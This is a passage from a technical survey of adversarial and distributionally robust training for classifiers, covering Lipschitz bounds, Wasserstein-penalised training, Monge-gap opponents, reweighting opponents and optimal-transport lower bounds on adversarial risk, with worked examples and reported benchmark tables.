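The loss of a deep network is not convex in the image, but it is usually convex in the output of the last hidden layer. Cranko and colleagues used this in 2018 to extend the Lipschitz bound to deep networks. Let $\phi$ be the map from an image to the features in the last hidden layer, and let $h$ be the loss as a function of those features. If an opponent moves the images by an average distance of $r$, the features move by an average of at most $r\operatorname{Lip}(\phi)$. The robust risk of the network is therefore at most the robust risk of the last layer, with an opponent who has this larger radius and moves the features directly. Since $h$ is convex, the result is

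$$R_{\text{rob}}\ \le\ R_{\text{std}}+r\,\operatorname{Lip}(h)\,\operatorname{Lip}(\phi).$$

This opponent moves the features directly, so it can choose features that no image produces, such as negative outputs from a ReLU layer. The radius is also calculated as if every image moved in the direction that the hidden layers stretch most, although this may happen only in a small part of the input space.

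The formula requires $\operatorname{Lip}(\phi)$, but computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. Cranko and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Kevin Scaman and Aladin Virmaux for this result. Researchers therefore use an upper bound instead. The simplest is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which Szegedy and colleagues used. Each additional layer can make this bound looser.

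The product can become very large. If each of 16 layers can double the size of a change, the product is 65,536. With a radius of 0.01 and a loss whose Lipschitz constant is 1, the Lipschitz bound then exceeds the standard risk by about 655, whereas a network that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3.

Cranko and colleagues also replace the product with a sum, which is easier to use as a penalty in training. If layer $j$ of $l$ layers has weight matrix $W_j$, and $\|W_j\|$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change, then

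$$\prod_{j=1}^{l}\|W_j\|\ \le\ \frac1l\sum_{j=1}^{l}\|W_j\|^{\,l}.$$

They point out that the right-hand side is almost the same as a penalty that Yuichi Yoshida and Takeru Miyato proposed in 2017, so the theory provides a robustness guarantee for an existing method. The theory also ties the strength of the penalty to the radius $r$, so the user does not have to find it by trial and error. But the sum is close to the product only when the layers have similar constants. With ten layers, five with constant 1 and five with constant 4, the product is 1,024 and the right-hand side is about 524,000.

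One remedy is to design the network so that no layer can stretch a change, as Parseval networks aim to do. The product is then at most 1, and the bound stays small at any depth. But this limits what the network can compute. If its score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, it cannot score one image +1 and another −1 unless they are at least 2 apart.

The bound would still be loose with an exact Lipschitz constant, because that constant is the steepest slope anywhere, including at inputs that look nothing like the data. Tu and colleagues use a weaker condition, which limits only how much the loss can rise per unit distance from a data point to any other input. The smallest rate that satisfies this condition can replace the Lipschitz constant in the bound, because when distance is penalised at that rate, no move from a data point raises the loss by more than the penalty. If all the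 data in the capped example lay at 3, for instance, the fastest rise from there would be 1.5 over a distance of 3.5, a rate of 3/7. The bound would fall from 0.5 to 3/14, which is exactly the robust risk. For a deep network, however, finding this smaller rate still requires a search over all possible inputs.

The Lipschitz bound can limit the error rate only through a surrogate loss that is never below the error, because the error itself jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between classes and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. In 2018, Yusuke Tsuzuku and colleagues instead applied the Lipschitz constant to each image separately. If the right class leads every other class by at least $m$, and this lead can shrink by at most $L$ per unit of change, no change smaller than $m/L$ can alter the classification. This method uses the large leads of easy images, which averaging the loss would obscure.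 An estimate of $L$ that is a thousand times too large still makes the certified distance, $m/L$, a thousand times too small.

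## Training neural networks against a worst-case distribution

The Lipschitz bound is too loose to guide the training of a deep network, and the robust risk is hard to compute because its opponent may choose among infinitely many distributions. In 2017 Sinha and colleagues made the problem manageable by no longer fixing the radius of the Wasserstein ball in advance. (The published version also lists Riccardo Volpi as an author.) Their opponent may choose any distribution but pays for the distance. With squared distance as the cost, training minimises

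$$F(\theta)=\sup_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big]-\lambda\,W_2(P,Q)^2\Big\}.$$

A large penalty $\lambda$ makes for a weak opponent. By duality, the problem splits into one search for each data point:

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\phi_\lambda(\theta;z)\big],\qquad \phi_\lambda(\theta;z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(\theta;z')-\lambda\|z'-z\|_2^2\big\}.$$

The split is possible because the points no longer share a limit on how far they can move. Instead, each point incurs a penalty proportional to the squared distance it moves, at the same rate for every point and regardless of how far the others move. The training procedure is therefore almost the same as standard adversarial training, with a penalty on distance in place of a fixed limit.

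### When the search finds the true maximum

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the data has Lipschitz constant $L$, the smoothness constant of the loss. This limits how sharply the loss can curve upwards. Subtracting $\lambda\|z'-z\|_2^2$ adds a downward curvature of $2\lambda$ in every direction, so if

$$\lambda>\frac{L}{2},$$

the opponent's objective is strongly concave. It has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it quickly.

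This removes two weaknesses of standard adversarial training. The search no longer stops at a poor local maximum, and ties between worst inputs cannot occur, so Danskin's theorem gives the true gradient for the training step. Sinha and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of $F$ then falls as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ training steps, up to a term for inexact searches. Ordinary training has the same rate. The loss need not be convex in the weights, but the result does not cover ReLU networks, because their gradient jumps at each kink and so no finite $L$ exists. Sinha and colleagues use a smoother unit, the ELU.

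For example, the loss $1-\cos x$ has smoothness constant 1 and equals 0.46 at a single data point $x=1$. With $\lambda=0.6$, just above the threshold of one half, the opponent moves the point to 1.81, where the loss is 1.24, the penalty is 0.39, and $\phi_\lambda$ is 0.84.

The same calculation gives a certificate. For every radius $r$,

$$\sup_{W_2(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big]\ \le\ \lambda r^2+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\phi_\lambda(\theta;z)\big].$$

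In the example, the bound at radius 0.5 is $0.15+0.84=0.99$, while the true robust risk is 0.93. The bound is exact at radius 0.81, the distance the opponent chose to move. Since robust risk is never below adversarial risk at the same radius, the bound also covers attacks with a separate budget for each point.

The certificate holds on a given test set without adjustment. To extend it from a training sample of size $n$ to the whole population, Sinha and colleagues add an error term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ but grows with the complexity of the network. They admit that the term may be too large for security-critical use.

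### The experiments of 2017

For MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with a penalty of about 0.37. The opponent's problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. All the methods they compared reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test digits, and their network withstood PGD attacks better than networks trained on one-step or PGD attacks with a matching budget. Their training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

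When the penalty was halved, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between methods became harder to see. Networks trained with a per-pixel limit did better against large attacks. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes a heuristic like the others when the opponent has a large budget.

They also trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart while an opponent altered the state of the system. An episode ended when the pole fell, when the cart strayed too far, or after 400 steps. When they doubled the weight of the pole, the robust controller lasted 334 steps on average, against 150 for an ordinary one. The averages were 400 and 245 with a pole half as long, and 399 and 190 with gravity five times as strong. The comparison included no other robust method.

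### The cost of a large penalty

In September 2026, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL and at Apple argued that the condition $\lambda>L/2$ defeats its own purpose in deep networks. The team includes Daniel Kuhn, who co-wrote the 2024 survey of distributionally robust optimisation. They point out that upper bounds on the ordinary Lipschitz constant reach about a million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and that the smoothness constant is generally at least as hard to bound.

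At the point the opponent chooses, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, which is $2\lambda$ times the distance moved. The distance is therefore at most $\operatorname{Lip}(\ell)/(2\lambda)$, which is less than $\operatorname{Lip}(\ell)/L$ under the condition $2\lambda > L$. If the loss curves sharply somewhere, $L$ is large and the opponent can barely move any point, so training against it is close to ordinary training.

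The cosine loss also shows the dilemma. A data point at $x=0$ has a loss of zero, and with $\lambda=0.6$ the opponent's best choice is to leave it there. With $\lambda=0.1$ the best choice is to move it 2.6 units, which raises the loss to 1.86. But the objective now has two peaks with a dip between them at the data point, where the slope is zero, so a gradient search that starts there never moves.

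The objection is strongest for large networks. A worst-case value of $L$ over all inputs can be far larger than the curvature near the data, which is why Sinha and colleagues could use a penalty of 0.37 and still have strong concavity for nearly all their training digits. Both teams agree that the theory gives no guarantee against a powerful adversary. If the search can miss the maximum, it may underestimate $\phi_\lambda$, so the certificate is also no longer valid.

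Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore accept a nonconcave problem and try to solve it better. They prove an upper bound on the trained model's error when the loss is convex in the weights. The bound is the sum of a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt H$ over $H$ steps and the average amount by which the opponent falls short of its maximum, so a better opponent in training gives a better guarantee.

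### Moves that waste distance

Their main observation is that the separate searches share a constraint. Suppose the opponent moves data point $z_i$ to $z_i'$. If the moves are optimal, no reshuffling $\sigma$ of the destinations can reduce the total squared distance:

$$\sum_i\|z_i-z_i'\|_2^2\ \le\ \sum_i\|z_i-z'_{\sigma(i)}\|_2^2.$$

A map is cyclically monotone if, for every finite group of points, reshuffling the altered points among the originals cannot shorten the total distance. The opponent's best map must have this property. Reshuffling leaves the set of altered points unchanged, and hence the average loss, so a reshuffling that shortened the total distance would reduce the opponent's penalty without reducing the loss. (If the opponent cannot change labels, all the points in the group must share a label.) The Monge gap of a map is the average distance per point that the best reshuffling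 would save. An opponent using that map falls short of the best achievable objective by at least $\lambda$ times this gap.

Gradient ascent from each sample, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call particle ascent, satisfies the rule when the data are one-dimensional and the steps are small. In their two-dimensional counterexample, the loss has a hill of height 200 on the right and one of height 500 on the left. With $\lambda=3$, ascent moves the left data point, $(-1,1)$, up the right-hand hill and the right data point, $(1,-1)$, up the left-hand one. Exchanging the two destinations would reduce the total squared distance from 36.6 to 28.0.

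Evaluating their loss at these points also shows how much the crossing matters.

| Destinations in the counterexample | Average loss | Average penalty | Opponent's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gradient searches | 314 | 55 | 259 |
| Same destinations, exchanged | 314 | 42 | 272 |
| Both points on the high hill | 469 | 65 | 403 |

Uncrossing the paths gains 13, while sending both points to the high hill gains 145, so most of the shortfall comes from the search stopping on the wrong hill. Cyclical monotonicity is necessary for the best attack but not sufficient, since an attack that moves no points also satisfies it.

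### Two ways to repair the attack

The first remedy, multi-start particle ascent, alternates between gradient ascent and an exchange of results within the batch. In each exchange, the method assigns each sample whichever altered point found so far has the highest loss after subtracting that sample's distance penalty. Several samples may receive the same point, as in the last row of the table. After a final exchange, the moves are cyclically monotone within the batch.

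Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that if the data come from a density that is positive everywhere, the method gets arbitrarily close to the global maximum with a probability that approaches 1 as the batch grows. This holds for any positive penalty. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size, and covering a space of images well would require an enormous batch.

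The second remedy trains another neural network as the opponent. By a classical theorem, a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function (or a subgradient where the function has a kink). Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore use an input-convex neural network, whose output is convex in its input because the weights between hidden layers are nonnegative and the activation functions are convex and increasing. They move each data point to the gradient of the output at that point. The opponent learns by gradient ascent while the classifier learns by gradient descent. The opponent's map applies to all the data instead of one batch.

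They tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with changes of length up to 0.5. Their baselines included an opponent network without the convexity constraint and two methods, Sinkhorn and Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao (WFR), that sample bad inputs at random from a smoothed version of the problem.

| Training method | Ordinary images | PGD | AutoAttack | Corrupted images | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
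| Ordinary | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% | 81.92% | not given |
| Standard adversarial | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 79.89% | 659 |
| Particle ascent | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 79.20% | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn | 90.00% | 53.12% | 49.61% | 79.41% | 6,241 |
| WFR | 91.03% | 53.28% | 50.37% | 81.10% | 6,396 |
| Unconstrained network | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% | 77.26% | 11,051 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 83.23% | 3,612 |
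| Input-convex network | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 82.77% | 4,037 |

The input-convex network improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.45 points over standard adversarial training, and each epoch took about six times as long. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write that it trains faster than every other distributionally robust baseline, but they also report that particle ascent takes a third of the time. They treat the small difference between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack as proof of robustness. It is good evidence against a common failure, in which a network resists attacks only because its gradients are obscured, but it is not a certified bound. They report each result as a single figure with no measure of spread.

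Cyclical monotonicity may not be the main cause of the improvement. It holds automatically if no image moves farther than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, because swapping destinations then cannot shorten the total distance. Two CIFAR images that differ by 0.1 in each of their 3,072 values are 5.5 units apart, eleven times the test budget. The measured Monge gaps were also tiny, at 0.0008 for particle ascent and 0.0000001 for the input-convex network. WFR had the largest gap, 0.0056, yet came third under AutoAttack. Better local maxima, or using one smooth map for all the images, could explain more of the gain than cyclical monotonicity does.

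Ordinary training still did best on two newer collections of similar photographs, although robust risk is supposed to protect against changes in the population as well as attacks. Ordinary training scored 87.12% on CIFAR-10.1 and 83.14% on CIFAR-10.2, compared with 82.56% and 80.12% for the input-convex network. On images with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, only the two new methods beat ordinary training on average, and their advantage came from the more severe corruptions. At the most severe of five levels, multi-start particle ascent scored 74.51%, the input-convex network 73.95% and ordinary training 68.41%, but ordinary training did best at the two mildest levels.

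The cart-pole task suits the theory better because the uncertain data have only two dimensions, the mass and length of the pole. A batch of 64 samples covers this space well. The table gives the average number of steps before failure, with a maximum of 1,000.

| Training method, $\lambda=1$ | Original | Heavy pole | Short pole | Strong gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 186 | 179 | 156 | 158 |
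| Standard adversarial | 345 | 286 | 240 | 244 |
| Particle ascent | 342 | 279 | 236 | 238 |
| WFR | 435 | 338 | 276 | 287 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 570 | 426 | 342 | 340 |
| Input-convex network | 829 | 725 | 562 | 473 |

The input-convex network also came first at penalties of 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.1, the controller trained with multi-start particle ascent lasted 516 steps in the original environment, only slightly longer than the 507 steps with WFR. Robustness alone does not explain these differences, because the ordinary controller failed after 186 steps even in the environment it had trained on. Sinha and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an opponent may help a controller explore, which would improve its performance even if the physics did not change.

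### Opponents who only reweight the data

Choosing a different set of distributions can remove all the benefit of robust training. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) considers an opponent that can only reweight data points, not move them, within a limit on an f-divergence such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

If the loss is the error rate, the opponent does best to put as much extra weight as possible on misclassified points. How much it can add depends only on their total share, not on which points they are. For the Pearson divergence, which measures the average squared change in weight, a classifier with error rate $e$ has the robust risk

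$$e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)},$$

where $\delta$ is the limit, as long as the result is below 1. With $\delta=0.04$, an error rate of 10% becomes 16% and one of 20% becomes 28%. Hu and colleagues prove for every f-divergence that the robust risk ranks classifiers in the same order as the standard risk until it reaches 1. Minimising one therefore minimises the other.

Training uses a surrogate loss, so they proved two further results. For common surrogates such as the logistic loss and cross-entropy, with a differentiable $f$, unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, at least one robust solution makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. When data are limited and the model has a single numerical output, every stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss gives outliers more influence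 without making the error rate robust. The result is less discouraging for regression, where training and testing can use the same loss and robust training does give protection as measured by that loss.

Hu and colleagues recommend letting the opponent reweight whole groups, such as classes or data sources, while keeping the proportions within each group fixed. The user has to choose the groups. Two classifiers with the same overall error rate can then have different robust risks, because the opponent can put more weight on a group where errors are concentrated.

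In a test with linear models on images of letters, ordinary training gave an error rate of 14.3%, which rose to 36.6% when the opponent changed the class proportions. Reweighting single points in training gave 15.2% and 34.7%, and reweighting groups gave 19.3% and 22.5%. On a set of satellite images, however, reweighting groups raised the ordinary error rate from 25.2% to 32.2% and left the worst-case rate almost unchanged.

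These results do not apply to Wasserstein sets, whose opponent can move points across the boundary between classes. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study an opponent who can both move points and reweight them. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a radius $r$, its robust risk is

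$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\exp\big(\phi_\lambda(\theta;z)/\lambda\big)\Big]\Big\},$$

where $\phi_\lambda$ is the penalised worst loss from Sinha and colleagues' method, with any suitable transport cost. The exponential gives more weight to the points that suffer most from an attack. For bounded classification losses that are Lipschitz in the input, Birrell and Shen prove that the lowest robust risk on a sample approaches the lowest robust risk on the population as the sample grows, under conditions on the complexity of the model.

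### Surrogate losses that rank classifiers wrongly

A lower surrogate robust risk does not always mean fewer errors, even when the adversary can move points. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that only the zero-one loss, up to a positive factor and a constant for each label, always ranks classifiers in the same order as the largest error rate in a Wasserstein ball. The result holds for every order of the Wasserstein distance, but it requires the rankings to agree on every finite dataset and for every pair of measurable classifiers.

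A second theorem shows that, at any positive radius, there is a dataset on which the surrogate robust risk is lower for a classifier with a robust error close to 100% than for one with a robust error of zero. The theorem applies when, for some input and label, one correct prediction has a lower loss than any wrong one, but another correct prediction has a loss at least as high as the best wrong one. Cross-entropy, hinge and logistic losses all meet this condition.

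For example, suppose there are two classes but all 100 data points have the same label. Classifier A gives the right label a probability of 0.501 everywhere, so it never makes a mistake, and its average cross-entropy is 0.691. Classifier B gives the right label a probability of almost 1 in a wide region around one data point and exactly 0.5 everywhere else. If ties count as errors, as they do for Le and colleagues, B is wrong on 99 points, but its average cross-entropy is lower, at 0.686. If the region is wide enough compared with the radius, the opponent cannot change which classifier has the lower cross-entropy or which makes fewer errors.

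The same problem arises in the example without an opponent, so robust optimisation did not create it. The theorem concerns specially constructed classifiers and does not show that training will find one like B. However, Le and colleagues found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower estimated robust error had the higher estimated robust cross-entropy.

To estimate the robust error directly, they search for the nearest misclassified version of each image, then solve a linear programme to divide the shared perturbation budget among the images. The method allocates none of it to images that would need too large a change to be misclassified. The table gives the lowest accuracy they found under any attack, using one ResNet-18 network for each dataset. The budget, measured by the largest change to any pixel, is 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

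| Dataset | No attack | Order infinity | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

Each accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Order infinity corresponds to the usual attacker, whose budget limits each image separately. At order 2, the attacker can share the same budget across images, which cuts the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than half. A good score against the usual attacker is therefore little evidence of low robust risk at lower orders.

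## The lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach

Trained networks do much worse under attack than on ordinary images. Better training may recover part of this loss, but some may be unavoidable because an attacker can sometimes make inputs from two classes identical. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the unavoidable part exactly for problems with two classes. Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof of a similar result three months later. Both proofs turn the question into a transport problem. For a finite dataset, this is a type of matching problem that operations researchers have long known how to solve.

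This result gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk of any classifier, whereas the earlier inequalities compared different risks of the same classifier. Here the loss is the error rate, and the two classes are equally likely.

### Pairs that nobody can tell apart

If two inputs from different classes are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can move both to their midpoint. The classifier must give both the same label there, so it misclassifies at least one. If the attacker can pair a share $M$ of one class with an equal share of the other in this way, every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least $M/2$.

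The theorem says that the best possible pairing gives the exact floor. With $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the input distributions of the two classes,

$$\inf_h R_{\text{adv}}(h;\varepsilon)=\tfrac12\big(1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\big),\qquad D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\inf_\pi\ \Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big(\|x-x'\|>2\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all plans for transporting $p_0$ to $p_1$. Trips of up to $2\varepsilon$ are free and longer ones cost 1 per unit of mass, so $D_\varepsilon$ is the share that no plan can match. With $\varepsilon=0$, the formula gives the lowest standard risk.

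Some classifier does reach this lower bound. For a finite dataset, suppose we draw a line between every two points of opposite classes that lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the largest number of connected pairs that share no points equals the smallest number of points that together touch every line. If we remove those points, the remaining points of opposite classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The regions an attacker can reach from one class then do not overlap those of the other, so a classifier can label every region correctly. Its only errors are on the removed points, which are exactly as many as the pairs in the largest such set.

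Suppose the budget is 1, class A has points at 0, 3 and 8, and class B has points at 1.5, 10.5 and 14. The B point at 1.5 is within 2 of the A points at 0 and 3, and no other points from opposite classes are that close. The B point can be paired only once, so there is at most one pair and the floor is one error in six. A classifier that predicts A below 9.25 and B above it reaches this floor, misclassifying only the point at 1.5. With no attacker, a classifier could get all six points right.

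### Two normal distributions

Let the inputs of the two classes follow normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. To find a good pairing, we shift the first distribution to the right by $2\varepsilon$, the largest distance allowed between matched inputs, and match the part that now overlaps the second distribution. The shifted distribution has mean $-1+2\varepsilon$, so for $\varepsilon<1$ the overlap is $2Q(1-\varepsilon)$, where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. No classifier can have an adversarial risk below half of this, $Q(1-\varepsilon)$.

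A classifier with its threshold at zero has exactly this risk. The attacker succeeds against a point of the first class if it lies above $-\varepsilon$, which happens with probability $Q(1-\varepsilon)$. By symmetry, the probability is the same for the second class. Since the pairing and the classifier give the same number, both must be optimal.

| Attack budget | Lowest adversarial risk | Adversarial risk with the threshold at zero |
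|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.25 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 0.75 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.691 |

At a budget of 0.5, the lowest possible error is almost twice as high as without an attack. The classifier in the table is the best one at every budget up to 1, so better training could not avoid this increase. A large gap between standard and adversarial risk therefore does not by itself show that a model was badly trained.

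At a budget of 1, the attacker can make the two distributions identical, so no classifier does better than guessing. At larger budgets, the threshold at zero is worse than always predicting the same class. Pydi and Jog point out that the best classifier can thus change abruptly while the lowest risk changes smoothly. They also prove that, in general, the lowest risk reaches one half exactly when the order-infinity Wasserstein distance between the classes is at most $2\varepsilon$.

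Ordinary Wasserstein distances are much less informative about smaller budgets. The usual transport plan between these two distributions moves every point to the right by 2. At a budget of 0.5, two points can be matched only if they are at most 1 apart, so this plan matches none of the mass, although a better plan matches 62% of it.

### When robustness costs accuracy

The best classifier for ordinary data is not always the best one under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues worked out an optimal classifier under attack for two normally distributed classes in any number of dimensions, provided that the classes have the same covariance and means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Some linear classifier is always optimal in this setting. When the features are independent with variance 1 and the attacker can change each one by up to $\varepsilon$, the attacker can erase the difference between the classes in every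 feature whose mean is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, so the best classifier ignores those features.

Suppose one feature has mean 1, another hundred have mean 0.1, and the budget is 0.1. Together, the weak features carry as much information as the strong one, but the attacker can reduce all their means to zero.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best for ordinary data (all features) | 0.079 | 0.262 |
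| Best under attack (strong feature only) | 0.159 | 0.184 |

The lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach here is 0.184, and reaching it doubles the error on ordinary data. Bhagoji and colleagues trace this conflict between adversarial risk and ordinary error to a mismatch between the distance that limits the attacker and the shape of the data. If the attacker's limit has the same shape as the data's covariance, the same classifier is best at every budget, as in the one-dimensional example.

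Even in one dimension, the best ordinary and adversarial classifiers differ if the classes have different variances. Pydi and Jog solve this case too. With both means at zero and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best ordinary classifier assigns points more than 1.36 from zero to the wider class. At an adversarial budget of 0.5, the best threshold is 2.35, which gives an adversarial risk of 0.455. The ordinary threshold would give 0.519, which is worse than guessing.

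### What the floor says about image classifiers

To compute the floor for real images, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and measured the distance between every two images of opposite classes. They used a standard assignment solver to find the best matching, and compared the results with the performance of networks trained and tested on PGD attacks that limit the length of the change to each image.

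The networks' error was above the lowest achievable level, and the gap grew with the attacker's budget. Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classes were the best separated of the three, in that an attacker needs a much larger budget to reduce every classifier to guessing. Overlap between the classes therefore cannot explain why training failed at the smallest budget on CIFAR-10.

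For attacks with a per-pixel limit, the lowest possible adversarial risk is usually zero. Pydi and Jog found that it stayed at zero for two CIFAR-10 classes up to a limit of 40/255. That is five times the limit on the RobustBench leaderboard, where the best entry fails on more than a quarter of images. The two results are not directly comparable, because the leaderboard covers ten classes and tests on images outside the training set.

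A floor of zero on a training set is also weak evidence about new images. If all training images of opposite classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training image classifies every attacked training image correctly, but it may do badly on other images. On average, the floor for a random sample is no higher than the floor for the population, because the best classifier for the sample can fit chance patterns in it.

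Pydi and Jog tried to get a more realistic lower bound by replacing each image with a cloud of noisy copies. For CIFAR-10 and changes of length up to 3, the bound rose from 0 to 0.25. But the noise had a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of opposite classes. With that much noise, someone deciding between two known images at that distance would be wrong 16% of the time even without an attack. The bound of 0.25 therefore applies to heavily blurred data, and little can be concluded from it about photographs.

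The floor assumes that the classifier's designer knows both distributions, so it leaves out the difficulty of learning from a sample. Bhagoji and colleagues also studied a learner who has to estimate the means of two normal distributions with $d$ features, and found the exact lowest error for each number of examples. This closed a gap left by Schmidt and colleagues, who had shown, for data with little noise, that learning a robust classifier takes between $\varepsilon^2d/\log d$ and $\varepsilon^2d$ examples, up to constant factors. Nobody has a comparable formula for photographs, so a trained network's error above the floor could come from too few images, an unsuitable architecture or a poor search for its weights.

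### A penalty on the decision boundary

Adversarial risk also has a simple geometric form. An attack turns a right answer into a wrong one exactly when the point lies within $\varepsilon$ of the region with the other label. Therefore

$$R_{\text{adv}}-R_{\text{std}}=\text{share of correctly classified data within }\varepsilon\text{ of the decision boundary}.$$

For small budgets and smooth data, this share is roughly $\varepsilon$ times the length of the boundary, with each stretch weighted by the data density there. In the two-normals example, the boundary is a single point where the density is 0.242. At a budget of 0.5, the approximate adversarial risk is $0.159+0.121=0.280$, compared with the true value of 0.309.

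Xu and colleagues found that robustness penalises the size of the weights in a support vector machine. For a classifier of any shape, it penalises the boundary instead, so a long, winding boundary through dense data incurs a large penalty. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) cites several papers that study such a "nonlocal perimeter" and how the best classifier changes as the adversary's budget shrinks to zero. This work connects adversarial training to the mathematics of minimal surfaces and soap films, which also minimise an area.

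### Convex surrogates and the cost of indecision

The lowest adversarial risk is a limit on the error rate, but training minimises a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also minimises the error rate. A convex surrogate that is consistent in ordinary classification may not be consistent under attack, as a small example shows.

If all the data of both classes lie at the point 0, the lowest error is one half, with or without an attack. Suppose the classifier answers with the sign of a score, and the surrogate is the logistic loss, which is $\log 2$, or 0.693, at a score of zero. Because the loss is convex, this is the lowest possible surrogate risk. Now suppose the score is 0.01 for inputs at or above zero and −0.01 for inputs below. An attacker can always move a point to the side with the wrong sign, so the adversarial error is 1, but the surrogate risk is only 0.698.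 As the scores shrink toward zero, the surrogate risk approaches its minimum while the adversarial error stays at 1.

Without an attacker, a hesitant score does no harm here, because either answer is right half the time. The attacker can choose the sign separately for each class. The same failure is possible with any convex surrogate, although it depends on data for which indecision is optimal. (The results of Le and colleagues on Wasserstein balls concern a different misalignment, between rankings of classifiers.)

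One remedy is a loss that penalises indecision more than a firm guess, such as the ramp loss, which is the hinge loss capped at 1. A score of zero has a loss of 1, whereas a firm answer of +1 everywhere has a loss of 0 on one class and 1 on the other, an average of one half. Minimising the ramp loss therefore leads to the right classifier in the example. However, the ramp loss is not convex, so a solver may miss the minimum.

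### The floor when the opponent shares its budget

The lowest robust risk can be higher than the lowest adversarial risk. Suppose one class is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the other is entirely at 0, and the budget is 0.25. Half of the first class lies within 0.5 of zero, so the lowest adversarial risk is 0.25. The order-1 opponent can spread the second class evenly between 0 and 0.5 and compress the first class into the same interval. Both changes move points by 0.25 on average, which is within the budget, and they make the two classes identical, so the lowest robust risk is 0.5.

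Pydi and Jog use these distributions with a budget of 0.75 and give the lowest adversarial risk as 3/8, but their theorem gives 1/2 at that budget because every point of the first class is within 1.5 of zero. The smaller budget corrects the example. Pydi and Jog leave open whether some transport cost like $D_\varepsilon$ gives the lowest robust risk in general.

For a finite dataset, however, the order-1 robust error of a given classifier is easy to describe. The opponent gains only by pushing correctly classified points over the boundary, and it starts with the nearest ones. If the nearest is at distance $\eta$ and the budget $r$ is small, the opponent pushes over part of that point's mass, and the worst error is

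$$\text{error rate}+\frac{r}{\eta}.$$

When the budget is small enough, the best classifier is the one with the largest $\eta$ among those that make the fewest errors. On separable data this is the maximum-margin classifier, which El Ghaoui obtained by giving each point its own budget.

For linear classifiers and any budget, the dual formula of Gao and Kleywegt turns the problem into

$$\min_{w,b}\ \ r\|w\|_*+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min\Big(1,\ \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big)\Big).$$

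This is the support vector machine with the ramp loss in place of the hinge loss. Protecting the error rate therefore gives the same norm penalty as protecting the hinge loss, but caps the loss of each point at 1, so a mislabelled point far on the wrong side has limited influence on the result.

### More classes and other losses

Most networks train on cross-entropy and have more than two classes. García Trillos and García Trillos extend the floor to both. For each data point $i$, let $\psi_i$ be the probability that the classifier gives the right label whatever the attacker does. If the attacker can bring a group of points with different labels to the same place, their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. The lowest adversarial cross-entropy on $n$ data points is then

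$$\min_\psi\ -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\psi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in G}\psi_i\le1\ \text{ for every such group }G.$$

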